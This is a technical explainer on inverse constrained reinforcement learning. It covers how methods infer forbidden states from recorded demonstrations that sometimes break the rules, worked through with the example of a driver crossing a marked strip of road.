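# Inferring constraints from noisy demonstrations that sometimes violate them

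## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations, and how violations get into the data

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring unstated constraints from recorded behaviour. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or actions regardless of their reward. A demonstrator, which can be a person or another program, performs a task while following the constraint. The learner has the recordings and knows the task's rewards, but has no description of the constraint. When the demonstrator passes up available reward, the learner infers that a constraint ruled it out.

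*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates constraint inference with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, and an agent trained in a simulator takes it. In the real world, a lion sits on that bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer route over the upper bridge, and a learner watching the expert can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without finding out why.

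The argument works because the expert never uses the lower bridge. If one recording in twenty showed the expert crossing it, the expert might have made a mistake, or the bridge might have been safe all along and the detours had some other cause. Human demonstrators make mistakes and recordings are imperfect, so a learner that works with real data will encounter violating demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories that enter a state or take an action that the true constraint forbids. In the recording alone, a violation looks the same as permitted behavior.

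### Rewards, costs and budgets

Nearly all of this work describes the task as a Markov decision process. That is a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau$ is one run of states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

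$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A model like this usually allows too much. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general-purpose car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may face a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that can accelerate it at only 4 m/s². They call both limits constraints, which is harmless as long as the demonstrator always complies, but the difference between them matters when the data contain violations. If the car is recorded at 120 km/h, the driver may well have been speeding. If it is recorded accelerating at 6 m/s², either the measurement or the supposed limit is wrong, because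 a driver cannot make the engine exceed its physical limit.

To write the constraint into the model, researchers use the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\alpha \ge 0$. The agent now maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to

$$J^c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \alpha .$$

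If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the constraint is hard, meaning the policy must have zero probability of visiting any state-action pair that carries a cost. If the budget is positive, the constraint limits the expected cost, and most papers call it "soft". *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. Three trips that use 1, 2 and 6 units average 3, so they satisfy the rule in expectation, but the third trip breaks the hard version.

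If a constraint is hard, a single genuine entry into a region by a demonstrator who never errs shows that the region is permitted. The same entry shows almost nothing if the constraint is bounded in expectation, because the bound applies to the policy's average and any one trajectory may exceed it. Doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget beforehand and learn only the cost. The size of the learned cost then determines how often the demonstrator may enter the region.

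### Why the learner starts with the reward

Behaviour alone does not determine which constraint a demonstrator was following. Scobee and Sastry point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so some reward can always explain the demonstrations without any constraint. Gaurav and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. Most ICRL methods avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known and attributing any behaviour it does not explain to the constraint.

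Assuming that the reward is known is often reasonable. Anwar and colleagues observe that many tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the "do this" half is often easy to write down. For a robot that has to reach a target, Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, suggest using the inverse of the distance to the target as the reward. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry instead estimated the reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. But the inferred constraints depend heavily on the reward. If it leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, such as a pleasant view, the learner will mistake that preference for a constraint.

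Even when the reward function is correct, several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows one set of paths across a grid that three different forbidden regions explain equally well. Methods usually choose the smallest constraint that explains the detours in the demonstrated paths.

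A constraint and a penalty subtracted from the reward can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior in a new setting. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which a short path earns 10, a longer one earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A ban on the short path explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short path's value to 8.5, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new setting, an agent under the ban still takes it, while an agent under the penalty switches to the short one. This difference also matters when demonstrators sometimes violate constraints, because under a finite penalty a large enough gain could make a violation worthwhile.

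### The loop

Given the reward, ICRL alternates between computing the best policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint by comparing that policy with the demonstrations. In the survey's grid-world example, the learner starts with no constraint, so its best policy runs straight from start to goal, while the expert's path bends. The learner forbids a region that its own policy used and the expert never visited, then computes the best policy again. The new path also bends, though perhaps in the wrong place, and again enters a region the expert never visited, so the learner forbids that region too. It repeats these steps until its policy reproduces the demonstrations.

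In continuous settings the learner cannot list regions one by one, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to output a feasibility score $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means forbidden and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one step near zero drags the whole trajectory down. Write $g(\tau)$ for the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the logarithm of that product: it points the way in which changing $\theta$ raises the trajectory's score fastest. Given $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ and $M$ trajectories $\hat\tau_1,\dots,\hat\tau_M$ from the current policy, each update moves $\theta$ in the direction

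$$\frac{g(\tau_1)+\dots+g(\tau_N)}{N}-\frac{g(\hat\tau_1)+\dots+g(\hat\tau_M)}{M}.$$

The left-hand sum raises the score wherever the demonstrator went, and the right-hand sum lowers it wherever the learner's own policy went. Where both go equally often, the two effects cancel. A learner could match the demonstrations trivially by forbidding everything that doesn't appear in them, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls scores back towards 1. They also set the budget slightly above zero. The network's output never quite reaches 1, so every action counts slightly against the budget, and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero.

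Gaurav and colleagues use a similar alternating method for constraints on expected cost. They keep the policies found so far and adjust the cost function to maximise those policies' cost while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. They prove that an idealised version converges to the expert's behaviour, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. The version they run replaces a difficult optimisation with an easier one and loses this guarantee, although it converged in their experiments.

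This procedure doesn't check whether a demonstration should be in the data. A demonstration that violates a constraint therefore has the same weight in the left-hand sum as any other, and it raises the score of the forbidden region it passed through.

### A driver and a marked strip

A small example helps compare ways of handling this. A driver repeatedly makes the same journey and can take either a short route that crosses a marked strip of road or a long route that avoids it. The learner is given the reward, which is $\Delta = 2$ units higher for the short route, but not the meaning of the markings. It must infer whether the strip is forbidden from 20 recorded trips, of which 3 cross the strip and 17 take the long route.

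The driver would cross on all 20 trips if crossing were permitted and the driver always maximised reward, and on none if crossing were forbidden and the driver always complied. In fact, the driver crossed on three. A learner that infers the strip is permitted therefore has to explain why the driver gave up 2 units on each of the other seventeen trips, while one that infers it is forbidden has to explain the three crossings.

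Suppose the learner's current policy crosses the strip on a fraction $p$ of its trips. Ignoring the pull towards 1, the net push on the strip's score is proportional to $0.15 - p$. The score falls while the policy crosses on every trip, and the three recorded crossings push it up again if the policy stops crossing altogether. The pushes balance only when the policy also crosses on 15% of trips. The loop does not settle what score produces that rate or whether such a score should count as "forbidden", because both depend on how one models the driver.

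### How a violation gets into the record

In laboratory work, demonstrations usually contain violations only when the experimenters choose to include them. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) generate demonstrations with trained agents, check each run against the true constraint, and mark the runs that break it so they can include or exclude them. Someone recording a real driver has no true constraint to check against, and the researchers note that real expert data is noisy and not guaranteed to comply.

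The simplest way for the driver to end up on the strip is a slip. The driver means to take the long route but gets distracted and misses the turning. Slips may become rarer as the stakes rise, or their rate may stay the same. Liu and colleagues produced the violations in their experiments by making the demonstrating agent take random actions, which is closer to slipping at a steady rate.

Black ice may also carry the driver across the markings even when the driver does everything right. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, study such random dynamics in a grid world where each move has a 0.1 chance of going in one of the seven unintended directions. They replace the hard constraint with a chance constraint, under which an action is acceptable if the probability that it leads into a given forbidden cell stays below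 a threshold, 0.25 in their test. This rules out steering straight at the cell, which leads into it with probability 0.9, but allows passing beside it, where the probability is about 0.014. A demonstrator who never aims at a forbidden cell but takes ten steps that each border one still has about a 13% chance of entering at least once, not far from the driver's 3 in 20.

Some recorded violations are sensor errors. Where the long route runs alongside the strip, a position error of a few metres can make a compliant trip appear to enter it. Gaurav and colleagues propose expectation-bounded constraints partly to handle noisy sensors. The budget covers both these errors and true violations, and their method has no separate model of the sensor.

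Another driver knows the rule but crosses on purpose. On three mornings, this driver was late for something important and judged the time saved to be worth breaking the rule. A demonstrator with a positive violation budget does much the same, using the permitted violations where they gain the most.

The strip may also never have been forbidden. The markings could be left over from old roadworks, in which case the three crossings were ordinary trips, and we would need to explain why the driver usually took the longer route.

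The main approaches to noisy demonstrations differ in how many of these explanations for a violation they can represent. The first assumes that every demonstrated state is permitted, which leaves only the last explanation. The maximum-likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry, for example, rejects any constraint that a demonstration breaks. The second treats a violation as a penalized mistake. It models slips and deliberate trade-offs together by giving each violation a finite penalty and assuming that the driver chooses better options more often but not always (the Boltzmann-rational model). The third assumes that demonstrators are near-optimal within a tolerance, which allows for clumsiness up to a stated margin. This margin concerns how well the driver drives, and it may or may not also excuse crossing a forbidden line. The fourth accounts for random dynamics by modeling randomness and ignorance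 separately. It treats ice and sensor noise as aleatoric uncertainty, which more recordings do not remove, and having only twenty trips as epistemic uncertainty, which more recordings reduce.

### The two possible mistakes

The learner can wrongly infer that a forbidden action is allowed. Scobee and Sastry warn that if some demonstrations break a constraint, their method may settle on a less restrictive set of constraints. This is worse than copying the driver's lapses, because an agent that maximises reward and believes the strip is open will cross it on every trip to gain the extra 2 units, whereas the driver crossed on only 3 trips in 20.

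The learner can instead forbid something that is permitted. The agent then always takes the long route and gives up 2 units each time. This mistake causes no visible harm, and the agent's later experience never corrects it because the agent never goes near the strip again. Which of the two mistakes is more serious depends on what the markings protect.

The benchmark of Liu and colleagues uses two measures that bear on these mistakes. The violation rate is the probability that the learned policy breaks the true constraint during a run, and the feasible reward is what the policy collects before any violation. Both are needed because they can rank methods differently. In a highway-driving task with a speed limit of 40 m/s, an adversarial method broke the limit in 14% of test runs, the lowest rate of the four methods compared, but averaged a feasible reward of −19.3. A method that learns a distribution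 over constraints broke the limit in 24% of runs and averaged −0.9. A low feasible reward can mean that the learner forbade too much, but it may have other causes. Liu and colleagues attribute the adversarial method's result to the penalties it adds directly to the reward. Computing either measure also requires knowing the true constraint. The benchmark's designers know it because they set it, but the learner watching the driver has only the twenty trips and the value of the short cut.

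## The view that every demonstrated state is permitted

The simplest approach is to assume that the demonstrator never violates the constraints. The learner then permanently marks a state as permitted if it appears in a demonstration even once. It doesn't need to estimate how often demonstrators make mistakes.

This view is nearly true for physical limits, such as an engine's maximum acceleration. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) hope to infer which joint movements a patient's body rules out from recordings of the patient standing up, because doctors often can't find the source of lower back pain. A hip that can't turn past a certain angle will never be recorded past it, apart from measurement error. The view is less reliable for movements that the patient avoids because they hurt, since people can push through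 pain. Experimenters can also enforce compliance, as Stocking and colleagues do in their simulations, where a safety controller overrides any action that would take the demonstrator into the forbidden region.

Scobee and Sastry's 2019 method, which the later work in this line builds on, allows for demonstrators who choose poor routes, as long as none of the routes is forbidden.

### Scoring a constraint by its likelihood

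Scobee and Sastry start from a model in which better-paid trajectories are exponentially more likely, and add a factor that removes the forbidden ones. For a constraint $C$, meaning a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau} e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau).$$

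$R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ equals 1 if the trajectory avoids $C$ and 0 if it enters $C$ anywhere. The partition function $Z(C)$ sums the weights of all permitted trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. The model therefore allows the demonstrator to choose a trajectory with less reward than the best one, but never one that violates the constraint.

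For $N$ independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i).$$

If no demonstration breaks either of two constraints, all their indicators equal 1 and their reward terms are the same. Their likelihoods then differ only through $Z(C)$, and the constraint with the smaller $Z(C)$ makes the data more likely. Let $\Phi(C)$ be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator enters $C$. Then $Z(C)=Z(\varnothing)\,(1-\Phi(C))$, where $\varnothing$ means no constraint. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained demonstrator would break most often, out of those that no recorded demonstration breaks.

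In the driver example, suppose the long route has a reward of 0, the short route has a reward of 2, and $\beta=1$. Without a ban, $Z=e^2+1\approx 8.39$, and the driver crosses the strip with probability $\Phi\approx 0.88$. With a ban, only the long route remains, so $Z=1$. Each trip by the long route is 8.39 times as likely with the ban as without it, which is a log-likelihood difference of $\ln 8.39 = 2.127$ nats (natural-log units).

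This method too needs a guard against forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that certain steps have, such as being on a marked surface), and add them one at a time:

1. Compute, for each candidate, the fraction of trajectories under the current model that would touch it at least once.
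2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration touches.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest fraction to the constraint set.
4. Update the model and repeat, until a new constraint barely improves the match between the predicted trajectories and the recorded ones.

They measure the match by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Picking one constraint at a time can miss the best combination, but they prove that two constraints picked this way remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove. The guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many constraints are picked.

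### What the method recovered

Scobee and Sastry first tried this on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated agent travelled from one bottom corner to the other and preferred short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the method identified one forbidden feature, then one forbidden action, then four forbidden states, and all six matched true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right along the bottom of the grid would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is no evidence of a ban.

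They also measured the false-positive rate, the share of selected constraints that the true system doesn't contain, averaged over ten draws of the data at each setting. The rate fell as they added demonstrations and rose as they lowered the stopping threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trajectories fitted the recordings closely but the false-positive rate was high, which is overfitting. They chose a threshold of 0.1 as a compromise.

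In the test with people, 16 volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. The method found an obstacle in the middle of the room but marked only some of its cells, because those already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty cells. A lower threshold would have recovered more of the obstacle, but at the risk of marking more empty cells. The result is encouraging for such a small experiment, though it is an easy case for the assumption, because people have little reason to walk into an obstacle they can see.

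Later work extended the method to continuous motion. Stocking and colleagues divided the states of a simulated pendulum into 100 candidate regions, and with suitable settings the true constraint ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. On a harder model with a four-dimensional state, five demonstrations were enough for the top two candidates to closely match the true region, although its edges didn't line up with the candidate grid. Such a mismatch can cause errors even when every demonstrator complies, because step 2 discards a whole candidate cell if a demonstrator legally passes through its permitted part. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* uses deep reinforcement learning to learn the distribution of expected trajectories instead of tabulating them, then samples from it to estimate how often each candidate constraint would be violated.

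With 100 demonstrations in a grid world, McPherson and colleagues' extension to random dynamics still picked a true constraint at its fifth step. Its sixth pick was false and lay right on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The method missed the true constraints outside that area.

### What one crossing does

All of these results depend on demonstrations that contain no violations. If even one demonstration enters $C$, one indicator is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Stocking and colleagues remark in their derivation that a constraint therefore does worse than no constraint at all if any demonstration breaks it.

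The driver's three crossings give "forbidden" a likelihood of exactly zero, which rules out the only alternative to "permitted". The learner therefore concludes that the strip is permitted, even though that hypothesis explains the twenty trips very poorly. With $\beta=1$, a driver who was free to cross would have crossed on about 18 of them, and the chance of three or fewer crossings would be about one in six trillion.

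If we delete the three crossings as failed demonstrations, the other seventeen trips each have probability 1 under the ban and 0.119 without it. The difference is $17\times 2.127\approx 36$ nats in favour of "forbidden", or odds of about $5\times10^{15}$ to 1. The driver, the road and the seventeen long trips are the same in both calculations, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether the three crossings were deleted before the inference began.

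A prior belief that the strip is forbidden doesn't help. Stocking and colleagues derive the probability of a constraint after $N$ clean demonstrations from Bayes' rule. Their printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the rule gives a plus; corrected, it reads

$$P(C\mid N\text{ clean})=\frac{P(C)}{P(C)+(1-\Phi)^N\,(1-P(C))}.$$

Suppose the learner starts by thinking there is a one in a thousand chance of a ban. Four long trips raise that to 83%. One crossing then reduces it to zero, and no number of long trips afterwards can raise it again.

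More data therefore makes the problem worse. If 1% of a driver's trips violate a real ban, the chance of recording no violations is 37% with 100 recordings and less than 1% with 500. Scobee and Sastry found that extra demonstrations reduce the number of false constraints. When the demonstrator sometimes violates constraints, extra demonstrations also remove true ones, eventually including every constraint that anyone ever breaks.

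The error can also be partial, which is harder to notice. If the learner divides the strip into several cells, it marks as permitted only the cells the driver crossed. It may still infer that the others are forbidden, but the learned constraint has a gap where the driver crossed, and an agent that maximises reward will use it on every trip.

Allowing for random dynamics removes one source of false evidence. With the chance constraints of McPherson and colleagues, a careful driver sliding on ice onto the strip doesn't show that the strip is permitted, though a deliberate crossing still does. When the method infers how much risk the demonstrator tolerated, it sets each cell's limit to at least the highest chance of entering that cell among the demonstrated actions. In their grid world, one demonstrator who steers straight at a forbidden cell raises its limit to 0.9. No action in that world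 has a higher chance of entering the cell, so the constraint no longer rules out any action.

### Screening the data first

The natural defence of this view is that nobody should give the learner a failed demonstration. A person who selects recordings to teach from is vouching for them. Scobee and Sastry rely on this explicitly in an appendix on random dynamics, where they assume that demonstrations are consistent with the constraints because someone selected them, and work out how the selection distorts the data. If an action leads to a forbidden state with probability $p$, screening removes a share $p$ of its uses. Suppose an agent takes a safe action and a risky action equally often, and the risky one leads to a forbidden state 20% of the time. After screening, the risky action makes up 44% of the recorded choices, and the learner has to correct for that.

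This is a good defence when something other than the constraint identifies the bad runs. A surgical trainer can reject a recording in which the patient was harmed without being able to state the rule the trainee broke. But most easily collected signals measure success at the task. Stocking and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations and kept the 65 that reached their goal. The same check would keep all twenty of the driver's trips, because the driver always arrived. Selecting the trips with the highest reward would be worse, because it would keep the three crossings and discard the seventeen trips that are evidence of a ban. Removing the crossings because they are rare would give the right answer if the strip is forbidden, but it assumes that rare behaviour is mistaken, which is what the learner is supposed to find out.

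The screening also has to be nearly perfect. A reviewer who catches 90% of violations has a 73% chance of catching all three of the driver's crossings. Over 200 trips with the same share of crossings, the reviewer has a 4% chance of catching all 30.

Scobee and Sastry say twice in their paper that they hope to relax the requirement. They first say they want to learn constraints that are "generally respected" without having to isolate the successful demonstrations beforehand. In the conclusion, they add that this may help when data isn't labeled as success or failure. The next work in the field focused on other problems. Anwar and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing indicator with a learned feasibility score, but the two major limitations they set out to fix were the earlier method's restriction to small discrete problems and its need to know the dynamics.

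### The same assumption in 2026

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still assumes that the expert's trajectories are optimal and comply with the constraint. This assumption avoids the need for unsafe data. Many ICRL methods let an agent explore during training, when it may break the constraint. Others avoid exploration but need recordings of agents that misbehaved. Exploring or collecting such recordings can be dangerous on a real robot. If the expert is reliable, the learner can instead generate its own examples of what to forbid.

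Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, first trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, adds random noise to the actions, and runs both the original and the altered actions through the network from the same starting state. It scores each run by its reward plus an estimate of later reward. When an altered run scores higher than the original, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour, because an optimal expert who was free to act that way would have done so. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a run must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and reward estimates are exact. The training also marks the demonstrated states as permitted and requires them to satisfy approximate KKT conditions, which describe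 an optimum under constraints.

The premise held up well in their simulations, where the predictions were only approximate. On five robot-locomotion tasks, at least 92% of the runs the method selected contained a forbidden state. Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that works from fixed recordings too but needs additional data that may contain violations. In four mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, dividing the area the regions share by the total area they cover. The overlap averaged 0.707 for their method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. On the locomotion tasks, policies trained with their learned constraints violated the true ones 35% to 97% less often than with ICSDICE, but earned lower reward on three of the five tasks. The researchers trained these policies partly on the additional data, but learned the constraint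 only from the expert recordings.

In their ablation tests, the learner rejected every transition in the additional data when it was trained only on the invented bad examples. Training only on the trusted expert recordings made it too permissive on four of the five tasks. The share of transitions it accepted was off by an average of 0.53 with the bad examples alone, 0.23 with the expert recordings alone, and 0.12 with both.

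Zhang and colleagues list several limitations, including the need for a known reward and for accurate predictions away from the demonstrations. They don't list demonstrators who break the constraint, although one of their tables gives a reason to consider them. As a reference, they ran a planner that knew the true map of each maze. In three of the four mazes, it still spent between 1.8% and 6% of its steps inside the forbidden region because the controller that followed the planned path cut corners. The maze demonstrations come from the same kind of planner and controller. The researchers call these demonstrations feasible and don't describe screening them for violations.

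The driver's twenty trips would give the method contradictory training signals. Replacing any of the seventeen long trips with an imagined crossing earns 2 units more, so the learner is trained to mark the strip as forbidden, but the three real crossings are demonstrations, which train it to mark the strip as permitted. No probability drops to zero, because both signals are terms in a sum that training tries to minimize. The outcome depends on how heavily the designer weights the two terms, and those weights contain no information about how often this driver makes mistakes.

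## The view that a violation is a costly mistake

A single recorded crossing rules out a hard ban. A simple fix is to assume that crossing carries a penalty instead of being impossible. A driver who incurs a penalty for each violation will rarely commit one, but three crossings in twenty trips are now possible, and the learner can compare how well "forbidden" and "permitted" explain all twenty trips.

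### Putting a price on a violation

Let the penalty $w$ be the amount of reward that a violation costs in the demonstrator's own estimation, and let $n_C(\tau)$ be the number of times the trajectory $\tau$ breaks the constraint $C$. The probability of a trajectory becomes

$$P(\tau\mid C,w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,(R(\tau)-w\,n_C(\tau))}}{Z(C,w)},$$

where $Z(C,w)$ again sums the numerator over all trajectories. With $w=0$ the constraint has no effect. As $w$ grows without limit, the probability of every violating trajectory goes to zero and we are back with the formula of Scobee and Sastry.

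The driver has only two options. Crossing is worth $\Delta - w$ and the long route is worth 0, so

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cross})}{1-P(\text{cross})}=\beta\,(\Delta-w).$$

If the strip is permitted, $w$ drops out and the log-odds are $\beta\Delta$. Each extra unit of penalty divides the odds of crossing by $e^\beta$, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes a mistake less often when its penalty is larger.

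Take $\beta=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $w=5$. The driver crosses with probability 0.881 if the strip is permitted and 0.047 if it is forbidden. A trip by the long route is then about 8 times as likely under the ban, which adds 2.08 nats to the case for "forbidden". A crossing is about 19 times as likely without the ban, which takes away 2.92 nats. The seventeen long trips and three crossings together give

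$$17\times 2.08-3\times 2.92\approx 26.6 \text{ nats}$$

in favour of "forbidden", or odds of about $3.5\times10^{11}$ to 1. The ratio of the two likelihoods is called the Bayes factor, and for $k$ crossings in $n$ trips its logarithm is

$$n\,\ln\frac{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta-w)}}-k\beta w .$$

Under the hard ban, deleting the three crossings gave about 36 nats of evidence that the strip is forbidden. Keeping them and treating them as mistakes lowers this by about 10 nats, but nobody has to decide beforehand which recordings to discard. The evidence can now also overcome a sceptical prior. A learner who starts at one chance in a thousand that the strip is forbidden still ends up with about 20 nats in favour of the ban. One crossing roughly cancels one and a half long trips, so the evidence would still slightly favour the ban with eight crossings in twenty, but a ninth would turn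 it against the ban.

All of this depends on $\beta$. The same twenty trips, with the gain and the penalty unchanged, give:

| $\beta$ | Crossing probability if permitted | Crossing probability if forbidden | Evidence for "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.047 | 26.6 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.182 | 14.7 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.426 | 3.4 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.493 | 0.35 nats |

A driver with $\beta=0.01$ chooses almost at random at the turning, so the choice carries almost no information about the markings. More trips can make up for this. At $\beta=0.1$, two hundred trips with thirty crossings would give about 34 nats. But the recordings also help show whether such a low $\beta$ is plausible, since a driver with $\beta=0.1$ who faced a ban would have less than a 1% chance of crossing three or fewer times in twenty trips. The learner could try to estimate both $\beta$ and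 $w$ from the same trips, but this has its own difficulties.

### Bayesian ICRL

The driver's strip is either forbidden or not, so the learner can compare the two cases directly. But a grid of 81 cells has $2^{81}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, far too many to check. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) use sampling instead in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Bayesian ICRL, produces a posterior distribution, meaning a probability for each possible constraint given the recordings, whereas earlier methods returned a single best guess.

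The constraint is a list with one entry per state, 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted, and alongside it the method keeps a penalty for entering a forbidden state. It explores the combinations with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that wander from one candidate to the next in such a way that they spend more time on the more probable ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the likelihood, and two of the inventors print the details of a sampling loop in a later variant, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, which scores a person's rankings of demonstrations instead of the demonstrations themselves. Put together, the procedure is:

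1. Start from a random list of forbidden states and a random penalty.
2. Propose a small change. Either flip one entry of the list or add a small random number to the penalty.
3. Work out how a Boltzmann-rational agent would act if the proposal were true. With $\beta=1$, this means computing, backwards from the end of the task, a value for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-w\,v(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

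   where $v(s,a)$ is 1 if the action violates the proposed constraint and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$.

4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the recorded actions to get the likelihood of the proposal, and multiply that by its prior probability.
5. Accept the proposal if the result is at least as high as for the current candidate. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay put.
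6. Repeat many times. The fraction of samples in which a state has the entry 1 estimates the probability that it is forbidden.

Liu and colleagues write the penalty in step 3 as a multiplier times the logarithm of an indicator that is 0 for a violation. Taken literally, this makes the penalty for any violation infinite, so one bad demonstration would again rule out a true constraint. The method can tolerate violations only if the penalty is finite, as it is in the 2024 variant.

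In the driver's case, suppose both hypotheses start out equally likely and the penalty is fixed at 5. With $\beta=1$, a chain that has reached "forbidden" accepts a flip to "permitted" about three times in a trillion proposals, so it practically never leaves. With $\beta=0.1$, it accepts about one flip in 29 and spends about 97% of its time at "forbidden". For a state that nobody has a reason to visit, flipping the entry hardly changes the likelihood, so the chain moves freely between the two values and spends close to 50% of its time at each. Scobee and Sastry's method left such a ban out of its answer, whereas a posterior near 50% lets the learner see that the recordings are not enough to decide whether the state is forbidden.

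Papadimitriou and colleagues say their method can handle suboptimal demonstrations and random environments, and they report that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. But a suboptimal demonstration need not violate a constraint, and Scobee and Sastry's model already allowed for poor routes. The finite penalty makes it possible to account for the driver who crosses the strip as well. Because the likelihood is calculated step by step, the learner can also use partial recordings, or even isolated state-action pairs.

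The main drawback is computing time, because step 3 solves the whole planning problem again for each proposed constraint. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in small parts of the environment and then combines them. For the related problem of inferring rewards, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) samples the action values first and computes the reward from them, which takes much less computation than deriving action values from a reward.

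The binary list treats each state as either forbidden at the full penalty or not forbidden at all, which usefully prevents a slight shortage of visits to a state from producing a slight constraint. The drawback is that every rule has the same penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown object that hitting a pedestrian and brushing a tree branch are not equally serious, and their variant learns a separate penalty for each feature.

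### A separate penalty for every feature

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, had already learned separate penalties, but for a different reason. They want an agent that makes trade-offs the way people do, such as when deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. In their view, a violation may be a sensible choice despite a large penalty, and the aim is to learn the size of that penalty.

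Their method builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward from behaviour. They split the reward in the constrained world into the known task reward minus a penalty, and make the penalty a weighted sum of features such as which cell the agent is in, which direction it moves and what colour the cell is. The learner raises the likelihood of the demonstrations by changing each feature's penalty in proportion to

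$$(\text{expected count under the current model})-(\text{average count in the demonstrations}).$$

The penalty on the strip goes up if the current model predicts more crossings than the recordings contain. For the driver, with $\beta=1$, the penalty starts at 0, where the model predicts crossings on 88% of trips, and stops rising at 3.73, where the model predicts them on 15%.

A penalty of 3.73 still leaves open whether the strip is forbidden, so Glazier and colleagues convert penalties into probabilities. They compute a pooled standard deviation $\sigma$ from the spread of the rewards in the original and the learned world, and set

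$$P(\text{forbidden})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

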